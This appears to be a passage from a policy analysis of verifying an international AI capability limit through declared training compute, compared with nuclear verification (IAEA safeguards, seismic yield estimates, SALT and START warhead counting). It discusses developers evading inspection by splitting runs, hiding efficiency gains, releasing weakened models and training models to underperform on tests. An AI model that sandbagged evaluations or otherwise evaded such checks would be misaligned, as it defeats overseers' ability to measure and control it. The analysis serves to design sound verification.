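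Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run. About 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of that run, which would keep the workload steady. But a treaty with a fixed capability limit can't raise its threshold just because other developers train bigger models.

A low chance of error for each developer adds up over many of them. If 20 developers declare amounts just below the bound trigger, each has nearly a 5% chance of being over the limit, and the chance that at least one is over is 64%. To keep that combined chance at 5%, the inspector would need a margin of about 260 and a trigger of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

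This calculation treats the developers as independent, but an underestimate of the field's progress affects them all, so misses tend to cluster. If methods improved 50× a year instead of 10×, every developer at the bound trigger would have an 11% chance of being over the limit.

### Rivals that know the rule

The 23% figure assumes that the developer chose its compute for reasons unrelated to the treaty. A rival that wants to break the limit knows the trigger and knows its own efficiency fairly well. It can use slightly less compute than the trigger and declare the amount truthfully.

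If 100 such rivals varied in efficiency as much as published models do, about 50 of them could break the limit this way without any response under the central trigger, compared with only about five under the bound trigger. A state that picked the best of several methods would probably have better odds than these averages. Honest developers might also stay just below the trigger to avoid an inspection, so a cluster of declarations there wouldn't prove that anyone was cheating.

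A response is also supposed to discourage violations, and false alarms weaken its ability to do so. Suppose a rival gains G by breaking the limit and loses L if it is sanctioned. Write h for the chance of a sanction if it violates and x for the chance if it complies. On average, violating is worth G − hL and complying is worth −xL, so complying is better when

(h − x) × L > G

Each percentage point of false alarms therefore undermines deterrence as much as a percentage point of missed violations. Sanctions based only on declared compute are especially weak deterrents. Under the bound trigger, a developer that declares 10^26 FLOP faces a sanction whatever its system can do. Both h and x are 100%, so the left side is zero and the developer has no reason to limit its capability. It has a reason to use less compute, but it can make up for the reduction with more efficient methods.

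O'Neill similarly argues that a government that treats even the weakest evidence as proof would never miss a violation, but it would accuse every innocent partner and the treaty would collapse. Doubtful accusations can also be useful to people who never wanted the treaty. Of twelve accusations the Reagan administration made against the Soviet Union in 1987, including one about nuclear tests, O'Neill found that half depended mainly on disputed facts.

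More accurate inspections can make an individual alarm less likely to be correct. O'Neill modelled a government and a treaty partner that each choose their best strategy knowing how accurate the government's test is. With a poor test, which indicated guilt in 30% of violations and 20% of innocent cases, the partner cheated 53% of the time. With a better test, which indicated guilt in 76% of violations and 10% of innocent cases, it cheated only 12% of the time. But the chance that a guilty result was correct fell from 63% to 50%, because the partner cheated so much less often. Critics could conclude from those alarms that the improved system was failing.

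An inspector can make it harder to hide below a fixed trigger by also checking some declarations at random. Suppose an inspection detects 90% of violations and wrongly reports one in 1% of compliant cases. If the inspector checks one in five developers below the trigger, h − x is 0.178, so the sanction must be at least 5.6 times as large as a rival's gain from cheating. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal scheme as one that induces the inspected party to obey the law. Conference slides by Krieger and co-authors similarly define effective nuclear safeguards as those under which a state's best strategy is to comply.

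Committing to a response in advance can also deter cheating. O'Neill credits the game theorist Michael Maschler with showing this, but doubts that a government would always keep such a promise, since it would sometimes have to accuse a partner it believed innocent. A treaty that makes inspections automatic above the trigger would largely solve this problem, because the government could inspect its partner without accusing it of cheating.

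### Inspecting before accusing

A false alarm that leads to an inspection does far less harm than one that leads to sanctions, so a treaty can set a low trigger for inspections and impose sanctions only if the inspectors find a violation. In O'Neill's example from nuclear testing, inspectors may drill at a site and check for radioactivity if a seismic signal looks like an explosion. Accusations would then almost never be false, though the system could still miss explosions that the seismic network didn't flag.

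For AI, take the same inspection as before, which detects 90% of violations and wrongly accuses 1% of compliant developers. If it finds a violation by the developer that declared 10^26 FLOP, the probability that the developer is over the limit rises from 23% to 96%. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to 3%. Applied to the 25 models on Epoch AI's list, the three designs give these averages:

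| Design | Inspections | Compliant developers sanctioned | Violations missed, out of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions above the central trigger | 0 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Sanctions above the bound trigger | 0 | 11 | 0.3 |
| Inspections above the bound trigger, sanctions only after a finding | 13 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The two-stage design misses slightly more violations than immediate sanctions at the same trigger, but it nearly eliminates mistaken sanctions. Its performance depends on the quality of the inspection. If developers can train their models to underperform on tests and inspectors detect only half of the violations, the two-stage design misses 1.3 of the 2.3 violations, which is not much better than the central trigger.

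Published proposals mostly use compute as this kind of first stage. *How to Catch a GPU* defines a compute threshold as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible, and says all compute above it must be verified. This is a trigger based on an upper bound. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that researchers want audits of models above such thresholds, along with outside audits of the developer's security and governance. In the US-China agreement that Daley imagines, a joint secretariat compares records of chip use and asks for access to a site if the records look suspicious. A confirmed breach leads to graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

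Inspections can do harm even when they clear a developer. Daley warns that they can reveal how a laboratory organises its training, how fast a state can mobilise computing power and which data centres do national-security work. A state that fears espionage may restrict access, which leaves the other side less certain and prompts it to demand more. If the threshold for inspection were low, this dispute would come up many times a year.

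An inspector could start with a less intrusive request, for the model's loss after pre-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that loss can forecast a model's strength at that stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss trend after OpenAI had published its own. A very low loss would be a good reason to inspect further, but a high loss wouldn't clear the developer, because it doesn't reflect anything the model later learns through reinforcement learning.

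Daley argues that if inspectors discover a violation only after the developer has trained and copied the model, their finding provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning. It may prevent little of the harm that the cost rule assigns to a missed violation. An inspection trigger therefore works best when it is based on planned compute, before training starts, with further checks during the run.

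### How nuclear inspectors set their error rates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces the same choices when it checks that states aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. It starts from a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be excluded. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for material lost in manufacture. In its inspection criteria, the agency also assumes that any state may have everything else it needs to make a weapon, regardless of what is known about that state. The significant quantity is therefore a worst-case figure, like the bound trigger.

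The agency chooses a detection probability separately. Its common levels are 20%, 50% and 90%. To find how many items to check in a store of N items, inspectors use

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

where β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion and D is the number of items a state would have to empty to obtain the significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with half a kilogram of plutonium in each. Taking 8 kg means emptying 16 of them. Checking 27 containers at random then gives a 90% chance of finding at least one empty, checking nine gives 50%, and checking three gives 20%. A state that took a little from every container would be harder to catch, so inspectors also make some more precise measurements.

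The agency generally sets the false-alarm rate at a small value such as 1%, to limit how many discrepancies it has to investigate. Suppose measurements at a plant show less plutonium than its accounts record, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 kg. For a 1% false-alarm rate, inspectors would investigate when more than 4.7 kg appears to be missing, and they would detect a real loss of 8 kg about 95% of the time. If the standard deviation were 4 kg, keeping the same false-alarm rate would cut the chance of detecting that loss to 37%. At a 1% rate, an agency that made 100 such checks a year would still expect one false alarm.

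A capability test based on declared compute can't come close to these error rates. Suppose the inspector wants only a 1% chance of accusing a developer whose system is exactly at the limit of 10^27 effective FLOP. If such developers vary in efficiency as much as published ones, the inspector could accuse only those that declared more than about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. The inspector would then catch a violator 90% of the time only if its system were about 300 times over the limit in effective compute. Declared compute is much better suited to telling inspectors what to check, as the significant quantity does. Inspectors then have to test the model itself, as they measure the plutonium.

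The significant quantity also has a firmer basis than any compute trigger, because the amount of plutonium a bomb needs doesn't shrink several-fold every year. The agency can therefore keep the same figure for a long time.

*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as a statistical test extended to an opponent who chooses how to cheat. For example, a state might take a significant quantity of plutonium all at once or in many small amounts, so nuclear inspectors also look for losses that build up over time. A developer could similarly train one model in five runs of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and declare each run separately. Each run is below the bound trigger and, taken alone, implies a 4% chance that the model is over the limit. The five runs total 10^26 FLOP, which implies a 23% chance, so a treaty has to apply its trigger to all the compute used to train a model.

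## A nuclear test limit judged through an uncertain conversion

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States couldn't directly measure the yield, or energy released, of a Soviet test. Its analysts recorded the seismic waves that reached stations in other countries and converted them to a yield, much as an AI inspector has to convert declared compute to capability. For more than a decade Americans argued about whether the Soviet Union was breaking the limit, largely because they disagreed about one term in the conversion.

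### From ground motion to kilotons

Analysts first work out a magnitude from each station's record and average the results:

magnitude = log₁₀(height of the wave / its period) + correction for distance

They then find the yield from a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield) + bias correction

A and B are constants. The formula serves the same purpose as an AI inspector's calibration curve. The known explosions were American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The bias correction accounts for rock at other sites that transmits seismic waves better or worse.

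*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains why a formula fitted in Nevada overstates the yield of explosions at the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy, while the old, cold rock under the Soviet site transmits the waves strongly. An explosion there therefore produces a larger magnitude than an equal one in Nevada.

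Evidence of this had existed since 1965, when the United States set off a test called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island and announced a yield of 80 kilotons. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons (van der Vink and Paine, 1993, *The Politics of Verification*).

The American government kept its values of A and B secret. However, Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, published a formula for part of the Kazakh site, with B equal to 0.787 and a bias of 0.35 magnitude units. On those figures, an analyst who left out the correction would overstate a yield by a factor of

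10^(0.35 / 0.787) ≈ 2.8

and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 420.

Leaving out the bias made a compliant state look guilty. An AI inspector who left out a rival's efficiency gains would make the opposite error and judge a violator compliant.

### The case that the Soviet Union was cheating

In 1976, when both countries began to observe the limit, the US Air Force's monitoring centre started reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. The next year the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the formula needed a bias correction. But according to van der Vink and Paine, they recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure they wouldn't underestimate the yield of a Soviet test.

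With Sykes's figures, applying only half the correction makes every estimate about 1.7 times the true yield. A 150-kiloton test looks like 250 kilotons, and any test above 90 kilotons appears to break the limit. The reviewers had in effect added a safety margin to the conversion, and officials who later read the estimates could easily mistake that margin for evidence.

In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. When asked in 1988 to explain this finding, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said the United States called violations likely because it couldn't verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. That reasoning is wrong, because the imprecision of a measurement isn't evidence either way.

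Outside critics at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a better argument in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984). Heritage objected that yield estimates were uncertain by a factor of two and that any bias correction was "at best an educated guess." But it pointed out that analysts could compare tests at the same site without knowing the bias, because the seismic waves had passed through the same rock. Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those between 1976 and 1978. If the earlier tests had been at the limit, the later ones were around 300 kilotons. For the later tests to be legal, the Soviet Union must have spent almost three years testing at no more than half the permitted yield, which Heritage found hard to believe.

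The Office of Technology Assessment replied that yields at the Kazakh site had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and mentioned a suggestion that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests there from an Arctic site. Sykes later found that no test at Shagan River, the area of the Kazakh site used for the largest explosions, had exceeded 120 kilotons between July 1973 and June 1979. Yields had risen, as the critics said, but the critics were wrong to assume that a state allowed to test up to 150 kilotons would always test at that limit.

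When analysts applied the full bias correction, the evidence of cheating largely disappeared. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the six largest Kazakh tests from 1976 to 1986 averaged 153 kilotons when estimated from the fastest waves alone, and 150 when surface waves were included. Even with a smaller correction, only about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the limit, and the same method put about as many American tests above it. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) likewise attributed the claims of cheating to a failure to account for geology. These results did not prove that every Soviet test was legal, but they matched what measurement error would produce if the Soviet Union was obeying the limit.

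### Where to draw the line for an accusation

The "factor of two" in this debate was a 95% range. If a test's true yield is 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates fall between 75 and 300. In powers of ten, the standard deviation is

log₁₀(2) / 1.96 = 0.154

Half of all estimates for a test at exactly 150 kilotons are therefore above the limit. If the United States had treated every estimate above 150 as a violation, it would have falsely accused the Soviet Union after about half of such tests. In a series of 20, the chance that at least one would be estimated at 225 kilotons or more is over 90%.

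To flag only clear breaches, the United States could set a line that a test at the limit has just a 5% chance of exceeding:

150 × 10^(1.645 × 0.154) ≈ 268 kilotons

To let few breaches pass, it could set a line that a test at the limit has a 95% chance of exceeding. This means dividing by the same factor of 1.79 instead of multiplying, which gives about 84 kilotons.

| True yield (kilotons) | Chance of an estimate above 84 | Above 150 | Above 268 |
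|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 100 | 69% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 200 | 99% | 79% | 20% |
| 300 | Almost certain | 97.5% | 62% |

The high line misses a test of 200 kilotons four times out of five. The low line flags most tests of 100 kilotons, which are legal. With that line, a state would have to stay under 47 kilotons, less than a third of what the treaty allows, to keep its chance of being flagged below 5%. Which line is better depends on how harmful a missed violation is compared with a false alarm.

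In the worked case, an AI inspector's 95% range is a factor of 22 in each direction instead of two, even with no allowance for a hidden lead. The inspector would have to move the lines about 13-fold either side of the limit, instead of 1.79-fold.

### Whether a cheat could use the uncertainty

In 1987 a Pentagon official told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading. A 300-kiloton test has only a 1 in 40 chance of producing an estimate of 150 or less, and an equal chance of producing one of 600 or more. The chance that two such tests would both look legal is 1 in 1,600, and for three it is 1 in 64,000. A state planning a series of large tests would have to expect at least one to reveal the violation.

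These odds assume that each test's error is independent. Random errors are, but an error in the bias correction affects every test at the site equally. If the correction were too large by 0.1 magnitude units, every Soviet test would look about 25% smaller, and a whole series at 200 kilotons could appear to be at 150. The same report says that most of the uncertainty about Soviet yields came from this kind of shared error, because no one had calibrated the site with explosions of independently measured yield. The critics therefore had a reasonable point until someone calibrated it, although a state could exploit the error only if it knew whether the correction was too large or too small.

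### How the two sides settled it

The original treaty addressed this by requiring each side to give the other the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct area. But the exchange would happen only after ratification, and the Senate delayed ratification partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. The first exchange of test data took place in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

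Exchanged figures could also be false, and the Heritage Foundation had warned that the Soviet Union could misreport yields to make all its tests look smaller. The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The stated 95% uncertainty was a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. However, misjudging the distance to the bomb by one metre changes an estimate near the limit by about 50 kilotons.

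In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site. For the Soviet test, American and Soviet on-site measurements gave 115 and 122 kilotons, according to a newspaper report that Sykes cites. Those values agreed with his and a colleague's calculations from distant seismic stations. For the American test, CORRTEX reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, while the Soviet news agency said that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, which was under it. American officials insisted that the test was below the limit. They may well have been right, since both CORRTEX figures exceeded the limit by less than the method's stated error, but Soviet officials could have made the same argument about their own tests for years.

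Sykes also checked yields that Soviet scientists had published for some old tests. He fitted a formula to explosions of announced yield, most of them outside the Soviet Union, and adjusted it for how well the rock at each site transmitted seismic waves. The newly published Soviet yields fit the formula very closely, though he had not used them to derive it. His average estimate for one test was 138 kilotons, and the announced yield was 140. Foreign stations had recorded the waves in 1972, so the Soviet Union could not have altered them to support false yields published in 1989.

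With better calibration, the highest average estimate for any Shagan River test under the treaty, up to mid-1988, was 170 kilotons. Sykes judged all the tests consistent with compliance. He conceded that his method couldn't detect a breach of 10% or less, but thought it could clearly identify a test of about 190 kilotons. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which narrowing the 95% range to a factor of 1.3 lowers the line for clear breaches from 268 kilotons to 187 and raises the line that lets few breaches pass from 84 to 120.

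The two governments had already agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly. Either side could still ask for consultations. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this to a speed limit, where police don't stop a driver whose radar reading is a few miles an hour too high. It warned that a state could abuse the allowance by passing off one or two deliberate breaches as accidents, so it recommended a limit that would not bring a particularly valuable military gain if slightly exceeded.

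The new rules allowed seismic and on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* gives 11 December as the date it took effect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of the joint experiments for this outcome.

The Cold War was also ending, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to better measurement. The factor of two had been good enough for the Nixon and Ford administrations. Van der Vink and Paine argue that later officials exaggerated the uncertainty because they opposed a complete ban on testing. They cite Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that time spent on such monitoring made it easier to resist demands for a full ban. Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of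 the Verification Protocols*, called the extra accuracy "completely unnecessary for national security." Paine and Cochran worked for an environmental group that wanted a full ban, while the Heritage Foundation wanted the United States to test larger weapons. In each case, people's views on whether the treaty could be verified matched their views on whether it was desirable.

### Why rock is easier to calibrate than a developer

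The rock under Kazakhstan barely changes in a human lifetime, so once scientists had measured the bias, they could correct for it in tests from 1976 as well as in later ones. If AI methods improved at 10× a year, they would create an error of the same size, a factor of 2.8, in a little over five months. A joint experiment between AI developers would be out of date well before negotiators finished debating it, if they took as long as they did over Kazakhstan.

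Because the rock didn't change, analysts could also compare Soviet tests with one another when the bias was in doubt. An AI inspector can't do this with a single developer's declarations, because the developer's methods may have improved between them. Models from the same firm also differ much more than explosions at the same site. Sykes found that the bias varied enough across Shagan River to change an estimate about 1.5-fold, and he divided the area into three parts to correct for it. The corresponding gap in efficiency between one firm's better and worse models was 41-fold.

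A treaty doesn't change how rock carries seismic waves, but a limit on compute gives developers a reason to look for training methods that need less of it. The Soviet Union's one way to weaken its seismic signals was to set off a bomb in a large underground cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that this could make the waves up to 70 times smaller. But it judged that no one could secretly dig a cavity big enough to muffle more than about 10 kilotons, so the method couldn't hide a test above the 150-kiloton limit. No comparable physical limit is known for the efficiency of AI training.

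Two states could still try to copy the joint experiments by each training a model with an agreed amount of compute and letting the other test it. But a developer could use mediocre methods for the joint run and keep its best ones for later, whereas the Soviet Union could not, for a joint experiment, change how well its rock transmitted seismic waves.

The errors that remained after calibration were also mostly random, so a cheating state could neither predict nor control them, but an AI developer knows its own efficiency fairly well. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield partly because a single large test would bring little military advantage and a long series would be detected. An AI developer may need only one training run above the limit, and can then copy the model freely.

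## Counting rules that charge each weapon with its maximum

Treaties on long-range missiles had to limit the number of nuclear warheads inside each missile. By the 1970s a single missile could carry several warheads and send them to different targets. Such missiles are called MIRVed, after the "multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles" that hold the warheads. Nobody could count the warheads from a distance, because satellites could photograph a missile silo but not its contents. American and Soviet negotiators therefore agreed to count each missile as carrying the most warheads its type had carried in tests, regardless of how many it actually held. An AI inspector could similarly assume that every developer has the greatest capability its declared compute could produce.

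### One test counts for every launcher

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), usually called SALT II, allowed each side up to 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles, with at most 820 on land. (A launcher is a silo or a submarine's launch tube.) The limit covered "launchers of the types developed and tested for launching" MIRVed missiles. Under a statement signed with the treaty, if one launcher had been tested this way, "all launchers of that type" counted. Similarly, a missile type counted as MIRVed once it had flown with two or more independently targetable warheads, even if it had also flown with only one.

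The rule mattered most for three Soviet missiles, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, which had flown in both single-warhead and MIRVed versions. In *The START Proposal*, a report for Congress, Lowenthal (1982) explained the American reasoning. Nobody could tell which version was in a closed silo, so the United States had to presume that the missile carried the most warheads seen in a test. The alternative was to have inspectors open the missiles, which he thought the Soviet Union would probably refuse and the United States might too. Inspections would also have to be repeated, since a state could add warheads after the inspectors left.

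In September 1977 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told President Carter that counting every missile of a type as MIRVed if the type had flown with MIRVs "even once" was a big concession. According to the Soviet *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977), Carter replied that the concession wasn't one-sided, because otherwise someone would have to check every missile.

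The rule depended on each side being able to observe the other's missile tests. Lowenthal cites testimony by Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, that a missile needs 20 to 30 test flights before its owner can rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of them. During a test flight, a missile radios performance data to the ground. SALT II banned encrypting these signals when that would impede verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty also banned adding warheads to existing types of land-based missile. It limited submarine-launched missiles to 14 warheads each.

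### Two fields of identical silos

The Soviet missile fields near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, had 180 launchers of the type that Americans associated with the MIRVed SS-19. American intelligence had indications that some of them held the older SS-11, which wasn't MIRVed, but no hard evidence on the mix. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* reports that Soviet negotiators said in 1976 that fewer than half of the launchers held MIRVed missiles. The negotiators wanted to treat the two fields as a special case.

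Carter wanted all 180 launchers to count. Gromyko called the question "artificially contrived" and said that American satellites could tell the launchers apart by their visible features. But the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that he then accepted Carter's position, though he called the decision painful. Every launcher in the two areas counted under the documents signed with the treaty.

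If the Soviet description was accurate and the mix hadn't changed by 1979, the rule counted at least 91 MIRVed missiles that the Soviet Union didn't have there, or 11% of its allowance of 820. This had little immediate effect, because the Soviet Union listed 608 MIRVed launchers on land in a declaration reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), which left room for another 212. SALT II also required launchers built or converted later to look different from outside if they held MIRVed missiles. A state could therefore avoid future overcounts by making the difference visible, and the two governments never had to agree on what was in the silos.

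The Senate never ratified SALT II. President Carter asked it to delay its debate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still said they would observe the treaty's limits, but President Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

### The cost of counting warheads at their maximum

SALT II used the rule to decide which launchers counted as MIRVed. Reagan's 1982 proposal for a new treaty would have limited the warheads themselves, to 5,000 on each side's missiles, of which 2,500 could be on land. Lowenthal calculated what would happen if each missile counted as carrying the most warheads with which its type had flown:

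| Missile | Number | Warheads carried | Warheads counted at the tested maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (American, on land) | 550 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| Poseidon (American, on submarines) | 320 | 2,880–3,200 | 4,480 |
| SS-18 (Soviet, on land) | 308 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

Either of the land-based missiles alone would have put its owner over the limit of 2,500. Lowenthal saw two further problems. If each Minuteman III counted as seven warheads, its owner would have a reason to install all seven. And if both sides had to scrap many launchers to meet the limit, each would have fewer targets to destroy in a surprise attack, which might make such an attack more tempting. But without a maximum rule, he wrote, a state could easily cheat by adding warheads to missiles it already had.

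Senator John Glenn doubted that tests revealed the maximum number of warheads a missile could carry. At a November 1977 hearing, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), he imagined a missile that released four or five warheads in a test although it had room for 50 or 75. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, replied that relying on an untested system would be a very big risk. Glenn also cited a 1974 estimate that the Soviet Union could fit up to 33,000 warheads on its existing missiles if it developed smaller warheads. That is about 14 for each missile launcher it declared in 1979.

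### How START I used throw-weight

The *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms (START I)*, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on missiles. For existing types, the two governments agreed how many warheads each missile would count as carrying. A new type counted as carrying the largest number of warheads it had flown with. If a missile simulated releasing a warhead, that counted as a release, which dealt with part of Glenn's objection.

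Some new types also had a minimum charge based on throw-weight, the weight of everything a missile can send towards its targets. This includes the warheads, the mechanism that releases them and any decoys. The minimum was

0.4 × throw-weight / weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type

rounded down to a whole number. The missile's charge was this minimum or the number shown in tests, whichever was larger. Some invented missiles show how the rule worked:

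| Throw-weight | Lightest warhead tested | Result of the formula | Most warheads released in a test | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 kg | 150 kg | 5.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2,000 kg | 150 kg | 5.3 | 8 | 8 |
| 2,000 kg | 75 kg | 10.7 | 3 | 10 |
| 1,000 kg | 250 kg | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 kg | 150 kg | 2.7 | 1 | 2 |

The last missile has flown with only one warhead but counts as carrying two, because its warhead is light enough to leave room for more. A new type counted as a single-warhead missile only if its warhead weighed at least a fifth of its throw-weight.

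The minimum applied to new types that had a single warhead or a multiple-warhead front section of an existing design. For a fundamentally new front section, the two sides would have to agree whether to use the minimum, and until they did, the number of warheads shown in tests applied. A separate protocol set out how to determine each missile's throw-weight, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* explains. START I also capped the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 tonnes.

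The 40% figure in START I was a compromise, set below the physical worst case. A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kg could lift thirteen 150 kg warheads if it carried nothing else, but the formula counts it as carrying five. The treaty also gave each side a limited number of inspections to check that missiles held no more warheads than the number counted.

A state could reduce the number of warheads counted for some existing missiles by removing up to 1,250 warheads in total. For every Minuteman III, and for any other missile that lost more than two warheads, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one. This made it harder to put the removed warheads back.

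### Why bombers counted for less than they could carry

START I's rules for bombers were much more lenient. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers counted as eight. Above those numbers, a bomber counted as the number of such missiles it was equipped to carry. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons, such as bombs and short-range missiles, counted as one warhead, however many it carried.

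SALT II would have allowed up to 20 long-range cruise missiles on an existing type of bomber. At that load, 150 American bombers could carry 3,000 cruise missiles but count as 1,500 warheads. The Washington Post reported in 1990 that "deliberate undercounting of bomber weapons" would let the United States go ahead with more than 1,600 new short-range missiles, although the treaty would cut its missile warheads by about 35%.

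The parties accepted this discount because they considered bombers less dangerous. A ballistic missile can reach the other side's silos in about half an hour, while a bomber takes hours and its crew can turn back. Carter had told Gromyko in 1977 that cruise missiles were too slow for a first strike and easy to identify in flight. The Arms Control Association traces the discount to an American effort to give bomber weapons less weight than missile warheads. The discount also suited the United States because it relied more heavily on bombers than the Soviet Union did.

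The bomber rule is a useful warning for AI inspectors. It shows that the number a treaty assigns to a weapon can be one that two governments agreed on, partly to encourage one kind of weapon over another, rather than an estimate of what the weapon can do. An inspector who treated START I's warhead totals as upper bounds would have badly underestimated how many warheads bombers could carry.

### Counting what is actually there

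New START, signed in 2010, stopped counting each missile as if it carried its maximum number of warheads. Its limit of 1,550 covered the warheads actually on deployed missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2012). A missile that could carry eight warheads but held four counted as four. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) notes that this was possible because inspectors could look inside missiles and count the warheads.

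Every nuclear bomber counted as one warhead. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called this a "fake" rule, since the bombers could carry 6 to 20 weapons each. A country with 60 bombers equipped for 20 weapons each, for example, could have 1,200 bomber weapons that counted as 60, and use the room this left under the limit for more warheads on missiles. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that because bombers aren't normally kept loaded, even a count of one could overstate the number of weapons ready to use. The United States had been willing to count the weapons assigned to each bomber, but Russia objected to the disclosure this required. Secrecy can't fully explain the low number, because a fixed count of ten wouldn't have required disclosure either.

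Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending its binding limits and each side's right to look inside the other's missiles. The two countries can still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, so they could in principle return to charging each weapon with its maximum number of warheads, but they can't verify the actual numbers without inspectors.

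### What would correspond to throw-weight

Compute is fairly similar to throw-weight. Both are physical quantities that an owner must use to get what a treaty restricts, and outsiders have some way of checking both. A cap on the number of AI chips a state may operate would be a natural counterpart to START I's throw-weight cap of 3,600 tonnes.

The throw-weight rule also needed a second number, the weight of the lightest warhead. For AI, this corresponds to the least compute that a developer needs to reach the treaty's capability limit:

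warheads a missile could carry = throw-weight / weight of the lightest warhead

models over the limit = declared compute / least compute needed for one

Suppose a treaty sets the limit at a score of 2.40. The reference method would need 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP to reach that score. If the best public methods are 6.4 times as efficient as typical ones, as assumed earlier, they are now about 20 times as efficient as the reference method and would need 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer that declared 10^25 FLOP has an eighth of that, so the rule would charge it with no models over the limit. If efficiency improves tenfold in a year, the best public methods would then need only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the rule would charge the same declaration with one model.

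Warheads became lighter too, which worried Glenn. But each one needs nuclear explosive and a heat shield for reentry, so a missile of known throw-weight can carry only a limited number. No known limit on learning gives a useful minimum for the compute needed to reach a given AI capability. An AI version of the rule would have to rely on the most efficient method anyone has demonstrated, much as START I used the lightest warhead tested on each type of missile.

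### Whether a model release resembles a flight test

Under an AI version of the SALT II rule, the inspector would charge everyone who declares 10^25 FLOP with at least the capability shown by any released model trained with that much compute. The rule would be fairly easy to apply because anyone can test a public model, whereas monitoring a missile test takes radars and listening stations. In the worked case, the charge would be about 2.05, the score that the best public methods reach, compared with the central estimate of 1.74.

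A developer with a hidden lead would still be above its charge. To exceed the limit of 2.40, it would need methods about eight times as efficient as the best public ones, a lead of 11 months if efficiency improves 10× a year.

The missile rule guarded against hidden leads because a state couldn't rely on a missile without flying it many times, and the other side's sensors could detect those flights. Developers also need to test their models, but they can do this inside a data centre, unseen by outsiders, and they don't have to release the model afterwards. Vance's reply to Glenn therefore doesn't work for AI, because a rival can be confident in a method that no outsider has seen in use.

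If a developer releases a model without disclosing its training compute, observers can see the model's capability but not how efficiently the developer used compute. They are like someone watching a missile release ten warheads without knowing its throw-weight. A developer could also release a weakened version of its model, like Glenn's missile that releases five warheads and keeps the rest.

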